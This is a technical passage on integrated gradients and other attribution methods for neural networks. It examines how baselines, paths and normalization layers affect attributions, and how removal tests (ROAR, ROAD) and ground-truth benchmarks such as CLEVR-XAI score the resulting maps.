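Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternative baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. One is the valid image furthest from the photograph, made by moving every colour value to the more distant end of its range. No feature can then match its baseline, but this image resembles a harsh negative and so contains a lot of information about the photograph. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth regions tend to get little attribution. Random noise avoids this bias, though some pixels will match the noise by chance unless one averages over many noisy baselines.

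They also considered baselines drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the photograph itself, and pointed out that averaging over them looks much like SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at noisy copies of the input. The formulas are similar, but the results can differ. In a linear model, these baselines lie above and below each feature's value equally often, so every attribution averages to zero (ignoring the limits on valid pixel values), whereas SmoothGrad multiplied by the input gives each coefficient times its feature's value.

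To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-ranked ones, and recorded how fast the logit fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. A removal test has to replace pixels with something, so it can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random, perhaps because the objects were mostly in the middle of the picture. They don't name a best baseline.

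The choice of baseline can also determine which path performs best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares three paths on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 classifier. It uses DiffID, a removal-test score that is higher for better rankings.

| Path | All-zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
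| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The paper concludes that the spectral path is robust to the baseline, and the spectral path's scores vary least across baselines. But replacing the default all-zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the straight line's score and cuts the spectral path's lead from 0.189 to 0.010. Most of the lead in the default setting therefore comes from the straight line's poor score with the all-zero baseline.

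### Shifting every input by a constant

What an all-zero image looks like depends on how the software encodes colours. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits encoded from −1 to 0. Instead of retraining, they changed only the biases in the first layer. For a shift m, weights w and bias b,

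w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so the two networks give the same outputs and the same gradients on corresponding images. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The plain-gradient maps were identical in both encodings. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline both changed, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. In the two-pixel example, the shifted input is (−1, 0), and an all-zero baseline gives attributions of (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). Integrated gradients did not change when the baseline was set to the lowest pixel value, which is black in both encodings.

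That approach also failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a pattern instead of a single number. They added a checkered box to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it, but the box still appeared in the maps. When they used a hand-drawn cat as the pattern, the map meant to explain a digit showed a cat.

They treat this as a failure of the methods, because the change makes no difference to the network. For integrated gradients, however, the attributions change because the input is shifted and the baseline is not. If the baseline is also shifted, to x′ + m, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and every point on the path corresponds to a point on the old one. The attributions are then the same for any m, including the cat. The experiments do show that neither zeros nor the lowest value is a safe baseline in general. Image software often subtracts an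 average colour before running the network, which makes an all-zero baseline grey. To get a black baseline, the user has to put a black image through the same preprocessing as the photographs.

### Averaging over training examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline. Their method, expected gradients, computes integrated gradients from many training examples and averages the results:

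EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Each sample uses a random training example x′ as the baseline and a random α between 0 and 1, and requires computing one gradient. The inputs to the network are now blends of two photographs rather than darkened copies of one. Path-sampled integrated gradients also average over baselines, but draw them from the path itself.

Completeness now means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the mean output over the baselines. Suppose the training set for the two-pixel example contains (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. Their mean output is 0.25, and the expected gradients at (0, 1) are 0.375 for each pixel, which add up to 0.75. The black object gets credit because half of the training images have a white pixel in its place.

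On 18 benchmarks with synthetic, correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients 17 times. The margins were small, typically about 3.73 against 3.67. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, which treats the benchmarks as 18 independent coin tosses. The benchmarks aren't independent, because they all score the same attributions, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The plain gradient scored about as badly as random numbers on the twelve benchmarks that use the signs of the attributions, but clearly better than random on the six that use only their sizes. This makes sense because a positive slope means a positive contribution only if the feature is above its reference value.

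Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients need more samples to converge than integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients also often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. This could happen because a patch of sky differs from what most training images have in the same place, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is rarely zero there. But a network may use the sky, and we can't tell from the attribution map whether it does.

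### Choosing the comparison

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. A doctor might ask why a patient's predicted risk is higher than a healthy person's, or why it is higher than that of the average patient on the ward. The answers differ, and neither is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the baseline among five choices that a study should report, and suggests choosing one that suits the data, such as a paraphrase when the input is a sentence.

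I find this defence convincing only when the baseline means something to the person asking.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that an average state that never occurs may be a poor baseline. In its test on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, all three variables got little importance near the centre of the region where the solutions move. Inputs there are close to the mean state, so with that state as the baseline, the formula gives small attributions regardless.

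Recent proposals differ on what should determine the baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the rule that the model's score at the baseline should be near zero. An object detector outputs box coordinates, which a black image doesn't bring close to zero, and a coordinate of zero wouldn't mean that nothing is there. The paper proposes choosing the baseline from the input alone and reading the attributions as explaining the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Completeness still holds, whatever the baseline's output is, but the attributions no longer account for the whole prediction.

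Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, choose the baseline by the model's output. With two classes, they consider an input neutral if its score is 0.5, and they recommend the neutral input closest to the one being explained that still resembles real data. Their algorithm searches for candidates by stepping towards random examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the score approaches 0.5. They tested it only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images.

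In the examples Morasso and colleagues show, this baseline gives only positive attributions, while others give mixed signs. They consider all-positive attributions easier to interpret, but the signs are mostly a consequence of which baseline is chosen. For example, the score 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂)) is 0.88 at (3, 1). The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) both score exactly 0.5, and (2, 2) is the nearest point that does. The attributions for x₁ and x₂ are 0.57 and −0.19 from (0, 0), but 0.19 and 0.19 from (2, 2). The sign for x₂ changes because x₂ = 1 lowers the score compared with x₂ = 0 but raises it compared with x₂ = 2.

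For a photograph, the nearest point with a neutral score may be the same photograph with a tiny, carefully designed change, like the altered microscope. Stepping towards real examples may avoid this, but that would need to be tested on real photographs. According to the summary in *FRInGe* (2026), most other remedies average over several baselines or weight them.

### Baselines for text

Multiplying a word's embedding by one half usually gives a vector that is not the embedding of any word, so a path that scales embeddings passes through inputs that no sentence could produce. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues still scaled embeddings to zero, for much the same practical reasons as for molecules.

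The 2017 paper also argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and that in the limit an unimportant word's embedding would have length zero. The paper doesn't report these lengths, and the argument matters only if the network responds to the length of an embedding. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attribute to the network being highly nonlinear. Pramanik and colleagues warn that attributions for language models depend heavily on the baseline and the path.

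Discretized integrated gradients stays closer to real sentences by replacing the straight line between the baseline and the input with a path whose points lie near the embeddings of actual words. Each position then has an embedding close to a real word's, but the words together may not form a sensible sentence.

Sequential integrated gradients move one word at a time from its baseline to its real embedding and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Completeness then applies to each word separately. The attributions of a word's coordinates add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word at its baseline. This difference is the word's deletion score, so the integral adds no information at the level of whole words. Like deletion, the method gives two words zero attribution each if either one alone is enough to produce the same output.

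### What normalization layers do to the path

Most current language models are transformers, which repeatedly normalize the vector for each word. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

N(z) = (z − mean) / √(σ² + ε)

The constant ε, often 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Multiplying the vector by α multiplies its mean and standard deviation by α too, so

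N(αz) = (z − mean) / √(σ² + ε/α²)

Unless α is very small, the last term is negligible and the scaling cancels. With σ = 1, the normalized vector reaches 98.8% of its final length by α = 0.02, the first of 50 evenly spaced points. If the output is a weighted sum of the normalized values, summing over those 50 points gives only about 3% of the change in output, and summing over 1,000 points gives 84%. A sum that includes α = 0 instead of α = 1 is too large, and with 50 points it gives more than six times the true change. The normalized vector grows more gradually for small embeddings. With σ = 0.05, it reaches only about 30% of its final length by α = 0.02.

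The individual attributions are also wrong. Where the scaling cancels, F(αx) = F(x), so each interior gradient is a multiple of the plain gradient, as in networks without biases, but here the factor is 1/α. If all 50 points lie in this region, the computed attributions are about 4.5 times gradient times input, and they add up to zero. Doubling the number of points adds about another 0.7 times gradient times input, until some points are close enough to zero for ε to matter. The completeness check reveals the problem. Placing more points near α = 0 helps. A non-zero baseline, such as the embedding of a padding token, also helps because the path then changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

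Real transformers cancel the scaling only partly, because a residual connection adds each block's input to its output. The sum is αz + B(N(αz)), where N is the normalization layer and B is the rest of the block. Once α is past the squeezed region near 0, B's output barely changes, while αz keeps growing. A later normalization layer removes the sum's overall length but keeps the proportions of its two parts, so the output can keep changing up to α = 1. Part of the change is still abrupt, because B's input is almost fully normalized very early on the path.

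Some models add position embeddings to the word embeddings to mark word order, and these can remove the jump. If α multiplies only the word embedding z, the layer receives αz + p, where p is the position embedding. The two terms have equal length when α is the length of p divided by the length of z, so the change is gradual unless p is very short. If the code scales the sum z + p, the scaling cancels as before. Other models mark word order by rotating vectors inside their attention layers, so they have no unscaled vector to make the change gradual.

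Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, doesn't cause this problem after training. It divides by averages stored during training, not by the spread of the current input, so a darker photograph stays darker after normalization.

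## Tests that remove features or check their location

The baseline, the path and the weight given to each part of the path can all change how a method ranks features. Researchers have no list of the pixels a trained classifier uses, so they test rankings indirectly. They delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the score falls, or they check whether those pixels lie on the object the network predicted.

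### How a removal test works

In a deletion test, the tester ranks an image's pixels by attribution and replaces them group by group with a neutral value such as black, starting with the highest-ranked group. The tester runs the network again after each replacement, plots the score against the share of pixels deleted, and calculates the area under the curve. If deleting a third of the pixels at a time takes the score from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.1 and then 0, the area is 0.32. A ranking that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 has an area of 0.62, which is worse because the score stayed high for longer.

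An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Another test deletes pixels from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, then measures the area between the two curves.

All these scores depend only on the order of the pixels. They don't measure completeness, which means that attributions add up to the correct total, so integrated gradients get no credit for having this property and Integrated Decision Gradients are not penalized for lacking it. The tests can also give different orders the same score. In the two-feature network F = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂), deleting either feature at (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, and deleting both lowers it to 0. The curve is the same whichever feature is deleted first, so attributions of 2/3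 and 1/3 get the same score as 1/3 and 2/3.

A method passes a stricter test, Sensitivity-n, if the attributions of any n features add up to the drop in output from removing those features together. For F, integrated gradients pass with n = 2 but fail with n = 1, because removing x₁ alone does not change the output although its attribution is 2/3. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* finds that none of the methods it considers passes for every n unless the network behaves linearly. It concludes that deleting features one at a time better explains each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better capture the effect of several features together.

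### The two tests of 2016

Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient in a deletion test on 150 random images. They blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels of each image, about 10% of the total, in 50 steps of 100. At each step they computed the average drop in score up to that point. The drop was larger for integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues adapted the procedure from Samek and colleagues, but replaced pixels with black instead of random values because a black image is a natural baseline for vision. Their integrated gradients also use a black baseline, which may give the method an advantage in the test.

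Their second test scores the maps without altering any images. They took 100 random ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and computed the share of each map's total that fell inside the boxes. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside the boxes on 82 of the images, and the average difference across all 100 was 8.4 percentage points.

The researchers used only images where the box covered less than two thirds of the image, since a box that fills the picture would contain most of any map. Blacking out the box also had to lower the score substantially, to ensure that the object mattered to the network. This makes the test more convincing, but the background could still have mattered too. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also highlight the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, a faithful map should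 score lower on this test for highlighting it.

### The advantage of multiplying by brightness

Integrated gradients multiply the averaged gradient by the pixel's colour value, which the plain gradient method in these tests does not do, so they tend to rank dark pixels low. This gives them an advantage in a deletion test, because blacking out a pixel that is already dark hardly changes the image.

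This advantage can decide the result even when the interior gradients add no information. Take the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9), where the output is 1.2. The gradient is (3, 1) at every scaled input, so averaging changes nothing. The plain gradient ranks x₁ first, and deleting x₁ lowers the output by 0.3. Integrated gradients are (0.3, 0.9), so they rank x₂ first, and deleting x₂ lowers the output by 0.9. Gradient times input would give the same ranking as integrated gradients with only one gradient computation.

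Multiplying by brightness can also skew the bounding-box test, because it moves attribution into the box if objects tend to be brighter than their surroundings and out of it if they tend to be darker.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper about explaining language models, groups integrated gradients with gradient times input, another method that multiplies gradients by the input. Comparing the two shows what the gradients at scaled-down inputs add.

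*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports this comparison for three networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, photographs of 37 pet breeds, and photographs of 102 flower species. It computes integrated gradients with 200 steps and an all-zero baseline, so the method differs from gradient times input only in averaging the gradients over those steps. The table gives DiffID scores, with gradient times input first and integrated gradients second.

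| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.238, 0.379 | 0.406, 0.526 | 0.226, 0.344 |
| Flowers | 0.122, 0.177 | 0.278, 0.318 | 0.200, 0.255 |
| ImageNet | 0.104, 0.159 | 0.188, 0.240 | 0.138, 0.192 |

Integrated gradients win all nine comparisons, and win on both insertion and deletion each time. This is the clearest evidence from removal tests that averaging itself improves the ranking. The gain is between 0.04 and 0.14, and about 0.05 for every network on ImageNet. This is small compared with the effect of the baseline. Using a blurred copy as the baseline nearly doubled the straight path's score for ResNet-18.

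### Scores for other weights and paths

Miglani and colleagues used the area between curves to test their division of the path into a steep part, where the logit completes 90% of its rise, and a flat part. They deleted pixels in steps of 10% by replacing them with zeros. To measure sensitivity to noise, they also made ten small random changes to each image and divided the largest resulting change in the attributions by the size of the original attributions.

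| Network | Area, steep part | Area, full path | Area, flat part | Sensitivity, steep part | Sensitivity, full path | Sensitivity, flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

The steep part alone ranks pixels best and is the least sensitive to noise. Including the flat part lowers the area by 10% to 14%, a modest loss given that the flat part's attributions have about twice the norm of the steep part's. The flat part scores well above zero, the value for a ranking whose top and bottom pixels matter equally. Its gradients may therefore carry real information, though some of its score could come from the multiplication by the input, which all three versions share.

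Walker and colleagues tested more variants on 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class. Their deletion test ends with a black image and their insertion test starts from a blurred one, and each changes 224 pixels at a time. The results for ResNet-101 were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Split IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
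| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Integrated Decision Gradients, which weight each gradient by the output's slope, also came first on two other networks and on two further insertion tests. But they differ from integrated gradients in both the weighting and the placement of steps. In a separate test on ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues varied these one at a time. With even steps, integrated gradients scored 0.167 on deletion and Integrated Decision Gradients scored 0.135. With steps concentrated where the logit rises, the scores were 0.146 and 0.110.

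Step placement accounts for over a third of the difference between 0.167 and 0.110, though Walker and colleagues consider its effect on integrated gradients minor. Besides reducing the error of the sum, their placement rule drops flat stretches much as Split IG does, because with 50 steps it computes no gradients in an interval where the logit completes less than 1% of its rise.

How other paths compare with the straight path depends on the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports DiffID scores on ImageNet with ResNet-18 of 0.342 for its own path, 0.251 for Guided IG, 0.182 for IG² and 0.159 for the straight path. On the flower photographs, IG² scored only 0.019, while the straight path scored 0.177. Guided IG did slightly worse than the straight path on pets with the same network.

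### Images that no network has seen

In all these tests, the network's score may drop only because the damaged image is unlike the training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. A method could then do well by choosing the pixels whose deletion most disrupts the network's output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

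Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones lack. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and trained five networks for each case.

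The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of deletion. Guided backpropagation blocks negative slopes on their way back through the network. All three methods had seemed to work without retraining. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. At 90% deletion, the best and worst of the three were only 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points apart, depending on the dataset, so plain and integrated gradients differed by at most that much.

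The signs of the values probably explain part of the poor result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring ranks values by size regardless of sign, so large negative values move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The 2016 deletion test had already ranked pixels by absolute value.

Much larger gains came from adding noise to each image 15 times, then either averaging the squared importance values or taking the variance of the unsquared values. On ImageNet and Food 101, the best method tested applied one of these steps to the plain gradient, which requires 15 gradients per image. Applying the same step to integrated gradients did less well and required 375, because Hooker and colleagues used 25 points on each path. In these tests, extra gradients at noisy copies of the input helped more than extra gradients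 at scaled copies.

Smaller retraining studies on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, also find little benefit from integrated gradients. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that the main features of the object remain visible after deleting the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients.

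### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network may use different pixels from the original. They also note that if several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are deleted. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original network.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrate that the two questions can have different answers. They generated examples with 16 features, all of which contained a shared random disturbance. Four of the features also contained a weak signal that determined the label. They then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the twelve were gone. They conclude that only retraining reveals that the ranking is bad.

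But the original model, fitted by least squares, can use the twelve features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Replacing the twelve with a constant spoils the subtraction, so that model depends on them. A model retrained after the replacement can still cancel the disturbance by comparing the four signal features with one another. ROAR therefore measures what information is left in the data, while attributions are supposed to describe how one particular network used its input.

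### What the shape of the gaps gives away

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much it learns this way in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a gap where the object was. The new network can use the gap to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

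Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, x′ is the altered image, and M is the mask, which records which pixels are missing. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. If every deleted pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class inflates the accuracy.

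To see how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, masks from a noise-averaged version of integrated gradients gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images.

This especially weakens the comparison with a random ranking, because a mask that follows the object reveals something about the class, while a random mask doesn't. The test itself may therefore cause some of the apparent failure of plain and integrated gradients in ROAR. Leakage can't explain all of that failure, because the squared, noise-averaged maps are also subject to it and still beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

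Rong and colleagues propose replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all of them together. This makes it much harder for a network to tell which pixels are original.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so a method's rank depended heavily on the order of deletion. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference with the new filling, since tests with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. They therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting test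 ROAD, "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes.

Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, since two tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports the same effect in ROAR, where smoothing its own method's maps raised their score to the level of the best competitors, even though smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another remedy, Eval-X, which scores maps using a substitute network trained on images with randomly masked pixels.

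Rong and colleagues tested integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, along with three noise-averaged versions of each, but they didn't test the plain gradient. Their results therefore don't show whether the narrow gap that Hooker and colleagues found between plain and integrated gradients would remain in a test with less leakage.

### Scores on current networks

Myana and colleagues ran insertion, deletion and location tests on six ImageNet classifiers, including recent convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their main tables don't include the plain gradient or gradient times input. The closest method to these in the tables is SmoothGrad, run with 50 noisy copies of each image. For the location test, they measured the overlap between each map and the outline of the object, which is the area the two share divided by the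 total area they cover. Integrated gradients ranked first and SmoothGrad second.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.395, 0.183 | 0.388, 0.514 | 0.078, 0.129 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359, 0.252 | 0.477, 0.544 | 0.064, 0.101 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169, 0.077 | 0.467, 0.560 | 0.083, 0.136 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535, 0.367 | 0.649, 0.798 | 0.054, 0.115 |
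| EVA-02 | 0.561, 0.385 | 0.726, 0.828 | 0.053, 0.104 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644, 0.429 | 0.679, 0.778 | 0.021, 0.030 |

Integrated gradients score best on every removal test, and SmoothGrad scores best on every overlap test. Integrated gradients multiply by the input but basic SmoothGrad doesn't, so the removal results have the same confound as the 2016 results.

The overlap score is also flawed, because it depends on how evenly a map's values are spread as well as on where the high values are. Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, count a pixel as marked if it exceeds a threshold, and average the score over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. A few extreme pixels can therefore push all the others below most of the thresholds. On ViT-Base, for example, their own method and IDGI have almost the same insertion scores (0.693 and 0.692) and deletion scores (0.490 and 0.494), but their overlap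 scores are 0.120 and 0.007.

Removal test results for the same method also differ between papers. Guided IG beat integrated gradients at deletion on all three networks that Walker and colleagues tested, and on all three ImageNet networks in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. But it lost on all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested. The networks and procedural details differ, so a lead in one benchmark is weak evidence that a method is better in general.

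The comparisons that isolate the effect of averaging gradients date from 2026, but they use convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015. Transformers respond differently to scaled inputs because of their normalization layers, so the gain of about 0.05 on ImageNet may not carry over to them. Adding gradient times input to a benchmark like Myana and colleagues' would show whether it does, and would require one gradient per image.

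## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a removal test, nobody knows in advance which pixels a good map should mark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached conflicting conclusions about which method is most faithful. Some researchers therefore build test cases where they know at least part of the answer before computing a map.

Boxes drawn around objects in photographs don't supply that answer because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may use other features.

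### Cues that the network has to use

One way to know the right answer is to plant a cue in the training images, but this works only if the network uses the cue. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and a set of models meant to have a known order of feature importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute that the order is known, because a network can rely on the background alone if both the foreground and the background predict the label. They also checked another benchmark, with photographs of dogs and birds, in which the background was supposed to be the right answer. A network trained on those photographs could classify them well from the foreground alone, the background alone, or both.

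Zhou and colleagues therefore make the natural cue useless before they add a new one. They take photographs of two similar bird species and flip each label with probability 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the new label is independent of the species. They then alter every image whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges of the picture or shifting the hue of a stripe. At r = 0.5, a network can do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. At other values of r, it must detect the alteration to exceed an accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

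A map should mark every pixel the alteration could have changed, even on unaltered images, because a missing watermark is evidence too. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute attributions of these pixels and divide by the total for the whole image. They argue that this ratio should be close to 1 for a network with near-perfect accuracy.

They trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tried consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the region. The best, GradientSHAP, put 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, on average. A random map would put 40% there.

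Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient but not integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. The most similar method they tested was GradientSHAP, which computes expected gradients, here with the whole test set as baselines. Its lead is mild evidence for averaging gradients along a path, but, as in the removal tests, multiplying by input minus baseline could also explain it.

The share of attribution in the region should rise as a network's accuracy rises during training, but it did so consistently only for GradientSHAP with watermarks. No method reliably found the faintest alterations, which people are least likely to notice themselves.

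In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds gradually became informative again. If Shapley values are used to share out the credit for accuracy above chance, the alteration gets at least 1.5 − r of it in a perfect network, which is at least 80% at r = 0.7. The plain gradient followed this range only for watermarks, and only on images that had one.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong. A highly accurate network must be using the cue, but its output may still respond to other pixels. Suppose a network's logit is 10w − 5, where w is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if not, plus small contributions from 10,000 other features. Each of these features is randomly 1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about ±1, so the network is almost never wrong. But in absolute value,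 the slopes add up to 10 for the watermark and 100 for the other features. A perfectly accurate gradient map therefore puts only 9% of its total on the watermark.

Squaring the slopes before adding them gives the watermark 100 and the other features 1, so the same map scores 99%. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the benchmarks combine the values in the same way.

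### Questions about rendered objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses a network that answers questions about images, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The images are computer renderings of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a grey floor. For this question, the relevant pixels are those of the sphere, and the rendering software provides its exact outline. The relevant pixels change with the question, so a map can't succeed by marking everything that looks like an object. The test also uses ordinary, undamaged images.

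The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object, and the network answers 98.2% of them correctly. Arras and colleagues measure the share of each map's total that falls on the object. For each method, they tried ten ways of combining the three colours and kept the best, which for this score involved squaring the values. The table shows the average shares for correctly answered questions. "Large" means the object covers more than 1,000 pixels, and the last column counts attribution on any object in the scene.

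| Method | Right object, all questions | Right object, large | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients, grey baseline | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient by 0.22 overall, though not on large objects. Arras and colleagues also used 100,000 more complex questions, many involving several objects. On the questions they kept, integrated gradients scored 0.67 and the plain gradient scored 0.45 under the strictest definition of relevance.

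The grey baseline probably accounts for much of this lead. It is the average colour of the training images, which is close to the colour of the floor, so attributions on the floor are near zero whatever the gradients are. This would explain why integrated gradients put 97% of their total on objects.

Dividing the first column of scores by the last roughly measures how well each method picks the right object, excluding the floor. The ratio is 0.73 for integrated gradients, 0.74 for the plain gradient, 0.77 for gradient times input and 0.89 for layer-wise relevance propagation. By this measure, averaging the gradients doesn't help find the object that the question is about. Multiplying the plain gradient by input minus grey would be a fairer comparison. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the colours around zero would have helped gradient times input.

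With a black baseline, integrated gradients scored 0.27, compared with 0.43 for gradient times input. Both methods multiply by the same colour values when the baseline is black, so averaging the gradients appears to have made the map worse. The comparison isn't exact, because Arras and colleagues also allowed versions of gradient times input that square the gradient. Still, the result contrasts with the removal tests, where averaging from an all-zero baseline improved the ranking in all nine comparisons.

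Arras and colleagues used the correct outlines to choose each method's settings, but someone explaining a real model doesn't have such outlines. To check whether the network might also use pixels outside the object, such as its shadow, they looked separately at questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, at 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the plain gradient.

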